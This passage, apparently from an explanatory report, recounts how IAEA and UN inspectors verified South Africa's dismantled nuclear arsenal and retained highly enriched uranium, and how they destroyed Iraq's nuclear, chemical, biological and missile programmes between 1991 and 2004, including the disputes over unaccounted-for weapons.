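These findings also depended on South Africa's behaviour. Von Baeckmann and colleagues credit both the technical evidence and the openness of the authorities, who promised access to any former weapons site and agreed to consider requests to visit others. Perricos said that the more transparency inspectors have, the more they can accept certain things. Inspectors would probably have been less willing to accept the same discrepancy from a government that had obstructed them. It is reasonable to treat cooperative states differently, because a government hiding uranium takes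 a serious risk by letting inspectors choose where to go. But the 1992 visit to Vastrap showed that officials can conceal things even while they cooperate.

The IAEA finished checking South Africa's initial report by 1995 but first drew the broader conclusion for the country in 2010. Part of the delay was because the conclusion requires an additional protocol, and South Africa's dates from 2002. The reasons for the remaining eight years are less clear, but the country's long and partly secret nuclear history probably slowed the search for undeclared activities.

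The waste took even longer. Kelley says the IAEA was still working out the contents of some HEU waste in 2012. Drums of mixed scrap and heavily contaminated filters are difficult to measure, and he describes this as an accounting problem that raised no fear of a revived weapons programme. The IAEA evidently agreed, because it had already drawn the broader conclusion in 2010.

Monitoring of the old weapons equipment ended sooner, in 2004. For about a decade, inspectors had visited the factories that received machine tools and presses from Circle, to confirm that the factories were using the equipment for peaceful work. By 2004 the machines had spread through ordinary industry, and the IAEA could spend its money better elsewhere.

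### The lost files

The inspectors had planned to keep the only detailed record of how the bombs were built and dismantled. After the comparisons in the vault, they and the South Africans trucked the programme's remaining papers into the desert and burned them. Perricos acknowledged that nobody could guarantee there were no other copies. The inspectors gave their own notes to Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, who had them locked in a safe. Perricos later said he did not know what had happened to the notes.

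According to Kelley, most of the wider set of reports and photographs was also lost. The IAEA had resented the influence of the United States and UNSCOM over its inspections in Iraq and wanted to keep control of its findings in South Africa, so it shared none of the detailed records with member states. Offices moved, people retired, and when staff looked for the files in 2004 they found almost nothing. Some papers turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

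Keeping bomb designs away from more than a hundred governments was sensible. But much of what disappeared was less dangerous, such as records of where inspectors went each day and how they reached their judgements. The IAEA could have stored a second copy of that material elsewhere. Only a few short public reports and the inspectors' recollections remain, and all of the inspectors have retired and many have died. Anyone who doubts the findings today cannot repeat the checks on the weapons.

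### Doubts and replies

In February 1995, *Rightwing goes nuclear* (Taljaard, 1995) reported allegations that South Africa had made 16 bombs instead of six, and that the IAEA had missed up to ten of them, which had ended up with right-wing groups. The allegations reportedly came from two British television journalists.

The uranium account makes this very unlikely. Ten more bombs of South Africa's design would have needed about 550 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, more than the Y-Plant's entire estimated output above 80 per cent enrichment. A design that needed only 25 kilograms per bomb would bring the total for 16 bombs down to 400 kilograms. That would still have used roughly all of that output, leaving nothing for the ingots that inspectors weighed at Pelindaba.

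A more serious objection is that the inspectors judged South Africa's honesty largely by South Africa's own records. They had some independent evidence, including the dating of the ink, their own uranium samples and information from foreign governments about where to look. The logs also had to be consistent with one another on feed, output, electricity and breakdowns over 15 years, which would have been difficult to arrange afterwards. The checks would have been much less likely to detect HEU that had never passed through the plants, such as HEU bought secretly from abroad. No evidence of such a purchase has emerged, but nobody looked very hard for one because of the agreement not to investigate suppliers.

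All this makes it highly probable that South Africa declared its HEU and dismantled every bomb. The evidence is weaker on smaller matters, such as whether someone kept a set of drawings.

### The uranium South Africa kept

The metal from the bombs was only part of the HEU that South Africa kept. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) estimates that by September 1991 the government had also set aside about 215 kilograms, enriched to an average of 46 per cent, for its Safari research reactor. Almost 170 kilograms more was mixed with uranium of lower enrichment and used in fuel for power stations.

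Outsiders can only estimate how much HEU South Africa has left. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), an American research institute, cites an assessment that the country had between 450 and 600 kilograms of unused HEU at the end of 2002. It says the uranium is in a secured vault at Pelindaba under 24-hour IAEA surveillance. *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*, by the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, covers only the metal from the bombs. It reports that about 220 kilograms (485 pounds) remained after South Africa used some to make medical isotopes. The Center for Public Integrity calls this enough for half a dozen bombs, though South Africa's own design would have used all of it in four.

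American officials worried mainly about theft. IAEA surveillance can reveal that uranium has gone missing, but the IAEA relies on South Africa to guard it. South African security had failed at least once, when intruders broke into Pelindaba. The United States paid for improvements, including scanners at the entrances. Yet the Center for Public Integrity (2015) found that a reporter who visited in 2014 got in twice without passing through a working scanner, because the guard waved him through the vehicle entrance.

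The Carnegie Endowment's *The Fate of South Africa's Nuclear Material* (2015) describes almost two decades of disagreement between the United States and South Africa over South Africa's highly enriched uranium (HEU). Washington asked South Africa either to dilute the HEU into low-enriched uranium or to hand it over for safekeeping. According to a university thesis, *The role of Highly Enriched Uranium in South Africa's nuclear diplomacy*, Washington pressed harder after the break-in and offered incentives, but South Africa refused.

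IOL's *Uranium stockpile will stay in country* reported foreign minister Maite Nkoana-Mashabane's argument that giving up the uranium "would be an admission" that South Africa could not look after it safely. IOL's *Terrorists could steal SA nuclear fuel* adds that South African officials regarded the talk of nuclear terrorism as an excuse to keep profitable technology from developing countries. South Africa was within its legal rights, and other countries also hold HEU for civil use, but that does not address the American concern that someone could steal the uranium. Diluting it at home would have removed most of that danger, although South Africa would have lost a material it was using to make medical isotopes.

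The uranium was still in South Africa in August 2024. Polity's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) reports that Gwede Mantashe, the minister responsible, confirmed that South Africa had declared it to the IAEA and that its enrichment level was classified. In 2026 Briefly News' *South Africans Terrified of Weapons-Grade Enriched Uranium in a Secret Location*, an article on a popular news site, described it as still in the country.

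## How UN inspectors destroyed Iraq's weapons plants, 1991–1996

Unlike in South Africa, inspectors arrived in Iraq while much of the equipment still existed, and they decided what to do with it. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687, and Iraq accepted them three days later.

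### What Resolution 687 required

The resolution ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, and to accept their "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless". Removal usually meant shipping an item abroad. Rendering harmless meant making it unusable where it stood, for example by filling a tank with concrete or sealing contaminated shells in a bunker.

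UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, explains that the ban covered stocks of chemical and biological agents, components, laboratories and factories as well as finished weapons. Iraq also had to give up all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with their main parts and the plants that made or repaired them.

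UNSCOM left the nuclear work to the IAEA's Action Team but supplied the team with vehicles, radios and medics, and could send it to sites that Iraq had not declared. The two organisations did not always get on. Kelley recalls that UNSCOM insisted on attaching a nuclear expert from its New York office to every Action Team inspection.

The IAEA had experienced inspectors, but UNSCOM had to recruit most of its experts from national laboratories and train them on the job. No international body had ever inspected missiles or biological weapons, and governments were still negotiating the treaty that would ban chemical weapons. UNSCOM sent its first team in June 1991, a month after the IAEA.

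In May the UN and Iraq exchanged letters that gave inspectors the right to enter any site without notice, copy records, interview staff, send samples abroad and choose where to destroy items. In August the Council ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in fields such as medicine and farming. The order suspended Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear energy, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. It also simplified the Action Team's work, because Iraq could no longer claim that it needed an enrichment plant to make reactor fuel.

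### How inspectors found the enrichment programme

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April, denied that the country had any material usable in nuclear weapons. A second, nine days later, listed some nuclear material and facilities but left out the enrichment programme. The IAEA had little information of its own to check these declarations against. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the agency's inspectors had visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year before the war, but that the areas they saw covered little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne was a member of the Action Team and led one of its inspections.

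The first team reached Iraq on 14 May 1991. Bombs had hit the centre of every important building at Tuwaitha. One group of inspectors looked for the reactor fuel. Iraqi staff had buried some of it in farmland during the air raids, and they readily showed the inspectors where. The other group looked for a secret centrifuge programme and found only stripped buildings. After the bombing, someone had wrecked some of these buildings further, scattered debris from elsewhere to cover traces, and burned records.

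The team also visited Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made electrical transformers. The site had an enormous power supply and long rows of identical distribution cabinets, far more than a transformer factory would need. The inspectors could not explain this, but they took photographs.

Soon after they left, aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. Intelligence also arrived about a programme to enrich uranium with calutrons. The discs were magnets for these machines, which fire a beam of electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different places. The method uses a great deal of electricity, and the United States had abandoned it after building its first atomic bombs. Veterans of that American programme studied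 the photographs of Tarmiya and helped the IAEA understand what the site was for.

A second team went to find the magnets in late June. Guards at a military camp kept the inspectors out for three days, and by the time they got in, the magnets were gone. Three days later the team arrived unannounced at another camp. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, much of it uncovered. UNMOVIC's history records that someone fired shots to stop the team from photographing the trucks.

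The Security Council pressed Iraq for a full account, and on 7 July Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment: calutrons, centrifuges and a chemical process. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. Some had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and Iraq had extracted the rest from phosphate rock while making fertiliser. Iraq was also building a second calutron plant, a copy of the one at Tarmiya, at Ash Sharqat in the north.

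Iraq's centrifuge programme was harder to find, although Western intelligence agencies had followed Iraq's purchases for years. They did not know about Al Furat, a centrifuge factory south of Baghdad that the coalition had never bombed. Kelley says Iraq accidentally revealed the factory's location. A United Nations report on the fourth inspection estimated that the factory could easily have made 600 centrifuges a year once fully running. Iraq had not yet installed the machine tools, and had dispersed them around 25 July in case of air attack.

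Kelley thinks the Action Team would almost certainly not have found the enrichment plants without outside help, mainly American imagery and calutron experts. But the outside experts also needed the inspectors, whose photographs from inside Tarmiya showed details that could not be seen from the air. Iraq then exposed the magnets by trying to hide them, because moving such heavy objects took convoys that were visible from aircraft and to inspectors. Smaller, lighter equipment would have been much easier to hide.

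### Demolishing the nuclear plants and removing the fuel

By September 1991 the inspectors were gathering uranium and enrichment equipment from across Iraq at Tuwaitha, and in October they began destroying the equipment. Iraqi workers did much of the labour while inspectors watched. They poured concrete into glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle radioactive material. The calutron magnets were harder to destroy because the metal was so thick, and Iraq had failed to blow some up before burying them in the desert. Systematic destruction of the magnets began in November.

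Al Atheer, which Iraq had described as a materials research centre, was the main site built for designing and making the bomb itself. Inspectors had suspected this, partly because of documents they seized in Baghdad in September 1991, and Iraq admitted it on 21 October. In November, inspectors examined several of the site's buildings closely for the first time and found further evidence of very heavy spending on weapons research, according to a United Nations report. Demolition crews blew up the casting building and the control building of an explosives test chamber on 13 and 14 April 1992, according to captions in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Photos of the Destruction of al-Atheer* (1992). The demolition of major nuclear buildings, including those at the enrichment sites, continued into May.

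The reactor fuel had to leave Iraq, because explosives and concrete cannot destroy uranium-235. Iraq had bought highly enriched uranium fuel from France and the Soviet Union for its research reactors. The unused Soviet fuel left on two flights, on 15 and 17 November 1991.

Used fuel is highly radioactive and needs heavy shielding, and the IAEA had trouble finding a country that would take it. Neither supplier wanted its fuel back, some countries had laws against importing nuclear waste, and environmental groups protested. The IAEA had been looking for a solution since July 1991. In November 1992 it wrote to the governments of several nuclear-weapon states, asking them to help find contractors and to reply by the end of February 1993. Russia eventually agreed to take the Soviet and French fuel.

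The inspectors had been right to look for the fuel first, because it turned out to be the most urgent problem. In August 1995 the IAEA learned that Iraq had started a crash programme before the war to extract HEU for a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel, which would have let it skip enrichment. Iraq did not divert any fuel, because the bombing damaged the equipment it needed.

Inspectors dealt less urgently with the 400 tonnes of natural uranium. It contained almost 3 tonnes of uranium-235, but Iraq could not use this in a bomb without an enrichment plant. The IAEA therefore kept most of the uranium under its control at Tuwaitha, and the United States removed a large amount of it after the 2003 invasion.

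Kelley estimates that nuclear inspectors spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, not counting UNSCOM's drivers, medics and other support staff. That is a hundred times the effort spent on the South African weapons inquiry, excluding work on the country's uranium accounts. The difference reflects Iraq's size, the number of its sites and its refusal to answer questions honestly.

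In August 1993, Down To Earth's *N weapons destroyed* quoted Kelley, who by then led an inspection team, as saying that "from a technical point of view" there was not much left to find. He seems to have been right about the plants and equipment, but inspectors still had much to find out about what Iraq had been doing. The IAEA did not learn of the crash programme until two years later.

### Chemical weapons at Muthanna

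Iraq had made most of its chemical weapons at Muthanna, a large complex north-west of Baghdad. *A Factual Report about the Implementation of Iraq's Obligations*, an Iraqi account, says that destruction began there in September 1991 with 12,500 empty bombs and shells. Destroying the filled weapons and bulk stocks took about 100 experts from 23 countries another two years. When they finished in 1994, they had destroyed more than 480,000 litres of chemical agent and over 28,000 munitions, including rockets, shells, bombs and missile warheads. More than four-fifths of the agent was mustard, which burns the skin and lungs, and the rest was the nerve agents sarin and tabun.

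Much of the stock was too corroded to move far, so UNSCOM destroyed it on the spot. UNMOVIC describes the process step by step:

- Teams brought the weapons and containers to a secure area and sorted them by content. They opened the least stable ones where they lay.
- They took the others to pits and opened them with small explosive charges, because many valves had rusted shut.
- They drained mustard and burned it in an incinerator. Nerve agents went to a hydrolysis plant, which broke them down chemically.
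- They cleaned the empty casings as far as possible, then crushed them or cut them up.

UNSCOM converted one of Iraq's sarin plants to break down the country's nerve agents. It demolished the plant when the work was done, because Iraq could have converted it back.

Destroying the raw materials was a bigger job than destroying the agents. The materials included about 3,000 tonnes of highly reactive chemicals, many of them in leaking drums. Inspectors piped acids into lagoons filled with crushed limestone and water, let the desert sun dry the harmless salts that formed, and covered them with concrete. When a drum was too dangerous to touch, a crane lowered it into the lagoon and a mechanical prod broke it open.

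Bombing had already wrecked most of the production plants, but inspectors had to make sure no important part survived in the ruins. They cut up reactors and pipework with explosive charges or filled them with concrete. Iraq was allowed to keep some general-purpose chemical equipment that inspectors could not clearly link to weapons, but the inspectors put a permanent tag on each item so they could check it later.

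UNSCOM put items that were too contaminated to clean or too dangerous to handle in two concrete bunkers and sealed the entrances with walls more than 1.5 metres thick. One bunker held 2,000 shells contaminated with mustard. Iraq said the other, which a bomb had hit during the war, contained 2,500 sarin rockets. Nobody verified that number, presumably because it would have been extremely dangerous to count damaged rockets full of nerve agent.

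Two inspections in May and June 1994 checked that the site was clean, and UNSCOM returned it to Iraq on 13 June under a 183-page agreement. Iraq promised to guard the bunkers and to ask permission before opening them. UNMOVIC found the seals intact in late 2002. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators reported that someone had broken into all the sealed structures and taken some of the equipment and materials. Unlike the agent UNSCOM had burned, the sealed contents were harmless only while someone guarded the site.

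### Missiles and launchers

The UN banned Iraq from having missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. The ban covered the Scuds Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, which could fly 300 kilometres, and Al Hussein, a version Iraq had developed that could reach 650. Iraq could still legally keep and build shorter-range missiles, so it kept engineers and factories that could also have worked on longer-range ones. Inspectors therefore could not destroy every missile plant as they had destroyed the enrichment plants, and had to find out what each one was making.

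UNSCOM began by counting the missiles that Iraq declared in 1991 and destroying them along with their equipment. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had secretly destroyed 92 other banned missiles that were not in that count, as well as mobile launchers and other equipment. Resolution 687 forbade this secret destruction, and UNSCOM then had to account for missiles that no longer existed.

Inspectors also had to get rid of ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel. They spread it thinly over the ground at Muthanna, watered it and harrowed it into the soil.

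### Al Hakam and the choice of what to spare

Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, had about twenty large buildings spread over 18 square kilometres of desert, 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Iraq said it had used the site only for peaceful purposes. This was hard to disprove, because a factory that grows bacteria for a weapon uses much the same vessels as one that grows them for vaccines or pesticides. UNSCOM spent several years gathering evidence about the plant, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had built it to develop, make, store and test biological weapons.

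The demolition took just over a month and ended on 20 June 1996. According to a United Nations press release (1996), 20 people from seven countries supervised the Iraqi workers. The workers blew up every building and removed the water, sewage and electrical systems. They also damaged several hundred pieces of equipment and set them in concrete so that nobody could repair them.

UNSCOM destroyed equipment that Iraq had bought for the weapons programme or used in it. It spared furniture, air conditioners, chillers and some other dual-use equipment, and gave them to the Iraqi government. Inspectors tagged the most important items so that they could check who was using them. They left the roads intact so that they could reach this remote site quickly if anyone tried to rebuild it.

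Inspectors therefore decided what to destroy based on an item's past as well as what it could do. A fermenter bought for a brewery could grow dangerous bacteria just as well as an identical one bought for Al Hakam, but only the Al Hakam fermenter was linked to the weapons programme. Destroying every machine that could contribute to a weapon would have closed hospitals, dairies and vaccine factories. Inspectors spared the general-purpose equipment at Muthanna for the same reason.

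This approach has two drawbacks. It requires good evidence of what each machine was for, which took years to collect at Al Hakam. It also requires someone to keep checking the tagged equipment for as long as it remains useful. The invasion ended the inspections, and RFE/RL's *UN Says Iraqi Nuclear-Related Materials Have Vanished* (October 2004) later reported an IAEA warning that high-precision equipment had disappeared from Iraq and that satellite images showed whole buildings dismantled. The missing equipment included items that inspectors had judged safe to leave in Iraq while they were monitoring them.

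### Speed or evidence

UNSCOM at first expected that the whole job might take as little as 90 days. Kelley says that inspectors feared their mandate would be ended before they had finished, so by late 1991 they were hurriedly destroying centrifuges and instruments, including carbon-fibre rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside centrifuges. If the inspectors had measured and compared the rotors first, they could have worked out how Iraq's designs had changed and how much its engineers had learned. They also demolished buildings without finding out exactly what experiments Iraq had run there or how well these had worked.

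The lost rotors would have helped other governments judge how long Iraq would need to rebuild its programme, since a country whose engineers had nearly built a reliable centrifuge could do so much faster than one whose engineers were still struggling. The rotors might also have revealed gaps in Iraq's declarations. Iraq soon took advantage of the haste. When inspectors asked about a building they had blown up, Iraqi officials replied that the inspectors must have known what it was. The inspectors also stopped keeping track of the wreckage, and it disappeared.

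Still, the inspectors had good reasons to act fast, and Kelley himself says they were right to worry. They had watched Iraq move the magnets from camp to camp, and it had dispersed the centrifuge machine tools just before inspectors reached the factory. Anything they left for later study might have been gone when they came back. Iraqi leaders also expected the inspections to end soon and planned to resume their banned programmes afterwards.

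Funding was also uncertain. Iraq was supposed to pay for the inspections, but until late 1996 UNSCOM relied mainly on frozen Iraqi assets and donations from governments. In October 1996 it warned the Security Council that without new funds it would have to start closing down its work in Iraq in January. Inspections stopped in December 1998. According to an IAEA summary published by the Acronym Institute, the agency had dismantled Iraq's nuclear weapons programme by then. If the inspectors had insisted on studying everything before destroying it, some of the equipment might still have been intact when they left.

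Leaving a working centrifuge behind would also have been a worse mistake than destroying a rotor too early. It could have given Iraq both a machine and a model to copy, whereas destroying a rotor too early meant that governments knew less about Iraq's progress. It made sense to risk losing that information, at least in 1991, when nobody knew how long the inspections would last.

The inspectors could have sent one rotor of each type abroad and destroyed the rest. Resolution 687 allowed removal, and UNSCOM did send Iraqi munitions and missile parts to foreign laboratories for study. A rotor is much easier to transport than a missile engine. The inspectors could not ship buildings out, but they had about six months to examine Al Atheer between Iraq's admission about the site and the first demolitions there. However, the people who had worked there did not give them honest answers.

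UNSCOM collected its evidence carefully and could justify what it destroyed, but the wait let Iraq keep Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, for five years after the ceasefire. Inspectors visited the plant during that time, which made secret production riskier for Iraq, and the delay would have been much harder to defend without those visits.

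## Why Iraq stayed under suspicion after its plants were destroyed, 1991–2004

By mid-1994 inspectors had blown up Iraq's main nuclear buildings and destroyed the chemical weapons it had handed over. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, claiming that Iraq still had banned weapons. Much of the suspicion arose because, in the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed weapons that Resolution 687 required it to show to inspectors.

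### Destruction without witnesses

Iraq declared part of its arsenal in April 1991 and hid the rest. That summer it destroyed much of what it had hidden, but told nobody until March 1992. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council* (Butler, 1998), an unofficial record of a briefing by UNSCOM's then chairman, gives figures for the declared and hidden shares.

| | Declared | Kept back |
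|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Missile warheads for chemical or biological agents | 30 | 45 |
| Operational mobile launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | None | All |

The 85 missiles were imports. An Iraqi inventory added seven that Iraq had built itself, which makes 92 in all.

To find out whether anything was left, UNSCOM drew up material balances for weapons, as the IAEA had done for uranium in South Africa. The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) contains UNSCOM's last full account, including this balance for imported missiles:

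**819 imported = 8 used before 1980 + 516 used in the war with Iran + 69 used in tests + 93 used in the 1991 war + 48 destroyed under supervision + 85 destroyed in secret**

Most of these numbers came from Iraqi documents, but independent sources confirmed many of the firings, and the foreign supplier gave UNSCOM the serial numbers of the engines. Inspectors dug up the remains of the secretly destroyed missiles in 1996 and 1997, and laboratory analysis identified engines from 83 of the 85. UNSCOM was satisfied that it had accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles.

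Most other weapons were harder to trace. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 29,662 chemical and biological munitions. According to figures reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM accepted that about 13,660 had been destroyed, although the explosions had left too little to count exactly. Iraq said it had melted another 15,900 empty munitions, which left nothing to count. About 100 munitions that Iraq said it had filled with biological agents were also unaccounted for. UNSCOM could not reconcile production with destruction for the biological programme as a whole, because it trusted neither set of figures.

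Sometimes inspectors could not be sure how many weapons there had been to destroy. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi document showing that the air force had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than Iraq had declared. Any bomb that had not been dropped might still exist, and digging up destruction sites could not show how many bombs pilots had dropped ten years earlier. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and refused to return it. *Disarming Iraq* (Conetta, 2003) reports Iraq's explanation that the document left out the records of three airbases.

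South Africa had also dismantled its weapons without outside witnesses, but it kept the uranium, which inspectors could weigh. In Iraq they had to count weapons from scrap, and Butler says Iraq chose methods of destruction that would hide how far its missile programme had advanced. Iraq said it had destroyed about 100 tonnes of missile parts at a site called Al Alam, but inspectors could find only 12 tonnes. Iraq then said it had dug up the rest and melted it. The ingots from this and other melting operations should have weighed about 200 tonnes, but inspectors could verify only 50. After that, Iraq said it had thrown some of the material into rivers and canals.

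Iraq also planted pieces of ordinary warheads at the sites where it said it had destroyed chemical and biological ones. It said it had destroyed some launchers in July 1991, then changed the date to October after UNSCOM produced aerial photographs showing no activity at the site in July. In a letter to the Security Council, Iraq explained the lack of records by saying "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". That is hard to believe, because the government had just accepted a resolution requiring international supervision.

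### Papers, pits and a defector

The inspectors collected their first large set of papers in two dawn raids on Baghdad office buildings in September 1991. Kelley says that about nine in ten of the inspectors were American, and that many of the team knew Arabic because they had to decide quickly which of thousands of pages to take. Iraq would not let them keep the papers from the first building. At the second, they refused to hand over what they had found, and Iraq let them leave with it after a stand-off of several days in the car park.

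Inspectors had already got two progress reports on the bomb programme out of Iraq. The reports described it explicitly and guided nuclear inspections for years. They also collected tens of thousands of pages of telexes, brochures and purchase orders showing how Iraq had bought equipment abroad, which helped governments improve their export controls.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. He had overseen the nuclear weapons effort and personally managed the centrifuge programme. Iraq presumably feared what he would reveal, and on 20 August it handed over a large store of hidden documents. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, records that Iraq later admitted these were only some of them. Iraq said it had burned the rest at a farm a few days before the handover.

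The papers showed how badly Iraq had misled UNSCOM during its first four years. Iraq now admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons and deployed them. It also raised its declared production of the nerve agent VX from 240 kilograms to 3.9 tonnes, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 19 February 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). The letter includes a report by international experts who met Iraqi officials that month and could not rule out that Iraq was still able to make VX.

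UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions it had given the Security Council, because it had generally based them on Iraq's word. From then on it wanted documents or physical remains for every claim. Between August 1997 and June 1998, inspectors surveyed and excavated every site where Iraq said they might find warhead remnants. They accounted for 43 to 45 of the 45 secretly destroyed chemical and biological warheads, but found no trace of about 50 conventional warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed.

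One of the excavations turned up pieces of special warheads at a site Iraq had not declared for them. Iraq said a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. In February 1998 it admitted it had destroyed warheads there. Laboratories then found traces linked to VX on some warhead fragments, although Iraq denied ever filling warheads with VX.

Iraq also said it had "lost" 550 mustard shells shortly after the 1991 war, and that their contents would have decayed long ago. In 1997 and 1998, inspectors recovered about a dozen other mustard shells at a former storage site, and the agent in them was still 94 to 97 per cent pure. Iraq could therefore not dismiss the 550 missing shells on the grounds that their contents had decayed, though the find did not prove that it had hidden them.

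### Who had to prove what

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused. The Security Council had told Iraq to disclose its programmes and UNSCOM to verify the disclosures. Shifting the burden of proof to UNSCOM would have favoured Iraq, which controlled the archives and the sites. Iraq had also repeatedly said that documents did not exist and later produced them.

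Conetta criticises this approach for assuming that Iraq could give a complete and consistent account of 20 years of weapons work if it wanted to. He doubts that a less developed country could come out of a decade of war with better records than the Pentagon, which in peacetime had lost track of 1.2 million protective suits.

UNSCOM was right that Iraq should provide the evidence, particularly after the discoveries of 1995. But Conetta's objection grew stronger once the weapons and many of the records were gone, because by 1998 a government with nothing left to hide could no longer have proved it. Other governments could either accept some uncertainty and watch for signs of rebuilding, or treat every gap in the evidence as a possible weapon.

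### Monitoring and its end

Long-term monitoring was meant to make that uncertainty tolerable. The Security Council approved a plan in October 1991, but Iraq did not accept the resolution behind it until November 1993. In 1994 the Action Team established a permanent presence, and by 1998 it had carried out about 1,500 visits and interviews. Most took place at non-nuclear sites such as machine-tool factories and chemical plants. Inspectors kept a database of machine tools across Iraq, recorded their serial numbers and returned often to check that nobody was using them for weapons work.

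UNSCOM did similar work on missiles and on chemical and biological equipment. According to UNSCOM's *Report to the Security Council* (1999), its monitors relied on remote cameras, aircraft and controls on Iraq's imports, under which other countries were to report sales of listed goods. Cameras and tags made it harder to produce new shells at a known factory. This mattered more for preventing rebuilding than finding a hidden store of old shells, which the cameras and tags could not do.

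Kelley describes the Action Team and the Iraqi office that dealt with it as allies from 1995 to 1998, each owing its existence to the other and able to show minor progress. Still, the two sides had a workable routine for checking the machines, and that routine depended on access.

That access ended in December 1998, when the inspectors left before American air strikes. Iraq did not let inspectors return for almost four years. According to Inter Press Service, a UN panel warned in March 1999 that the longer monitoring remained suspended, the greater the risk that Iraq might rebuild its programmes or keep banned items. By then, American officials had acknowledged that intelligence agents had worked inside UNSCOM. Kelley says that UNSCOM ruined its reputation by letting some missile inspectors plant sensors unrelated to their mandate. The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in 1999.

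Satellite images could still settle some questions. In 2002, informants said that Iraq had removed the generators from an underground power station near Mosul and was using the space for nuclear work. The station was supposed to pump cold water from the bottom of a reservoir to a smaller one on a hilltop, then let it run back down to generate electricity. Heat images showed that the hilltop water was cold while the summer sun had warmed the surface of the main reservoir, so the pumps were evidently still working. But satellite images could not show serial numbers inside a factory, and Kelley says that monitoring from abroad resolved few issues.

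The break also affected what foreign governments knew. In 1995 Kelley had tried to persuade American agencies to document the old nuclear programme, but they considered it dead and had moved on. By 2002, he says, new American analysts were starting almost from scratch and reusing reports from the 1980s. Kelley was a senior member of the Action Team, so he is not a neutral witness in its disputes with Washington. But poor information was circulating. *Disarming Iraq* (1999), a Washington Institute forum report, stated that Iraq had kept components of a nuclear bomb. Neither the later inspections nor the search after the invasion confirmed this.

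### The test of 2002–2004

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, when an American invasion already looked likely. The US government claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its main pieces of evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges.

The Action Team, by then renamed the Iraq Nuclear Verification Office, checked this at the trading company that had asked for the tubes. Kelley reports that the specifications matched the casing of an Italian rocket and were unsuitable for centrifuges. The tubes were also cheap, contrary to American claims. Searches at other companies showed that magnets mentioned in the press were for loudspeakers. At these companies, a French-led team made two exact copies of each computer drive and gave one to Iraq in a sealed container, so that Iraq could compare the copies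 if it suspected tampering.

The IAEA's director general wrote in March 2003 that the agency had carried out more than 200 inspections at 150 locations and found "no substantiated evidence" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He still wanted monitoring to continue in case inspectors had missed something. UNMOVIC found a small number of empty chemical munitions. It also supervised the destruction of about 65 Al Samoud missiles, a newer type whose range exceeded the 150-kilometre limit.

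UNMOVIC still listed old items as unresolved, including about 50 missile warheads and about 650 filled munitions. Conetta notes that UNMOVIC also reopened part of the missile count, because it thought UNSCOM had too readily accepted Iraq's claim to have used 14 Scuds in tests. This raised the number of missiles in doubt, though no one had found one. An item was "unaccounted for" if Iraq could not prove what had happened to it, but readers could easily mistake the list for an inventory of hidden weapons.

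After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons and questioned captured officials from May 2003 to September 2004. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led work on the group's final report.

| | US government's claim | UN inspectors, by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Iraq was rebuilding it | No substantiated evidence of revival | Ended in 1991; the ability to rebuild it had declined since |
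| Chemical and biological weapons | Iraq had stocks | Old items unaccounted for; a few empty munitions found | Iraq had destroyed its stocks after the 1991 war |
| Intent | Saddam Hussein wanted such weapons | Largely outside their task | He wanted to revive them after sanctions ended |

The survey group could not prove that nothing was left either. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told the US Senate he could not answer every question about old stocks, but judged that "retained stocks do not exist". Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* says the findings largely confirmed earlier reports. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the findings showed that American assessments of Iraq's capabilities had been mostly wrong, while those of Saddam's intentions were probably right.

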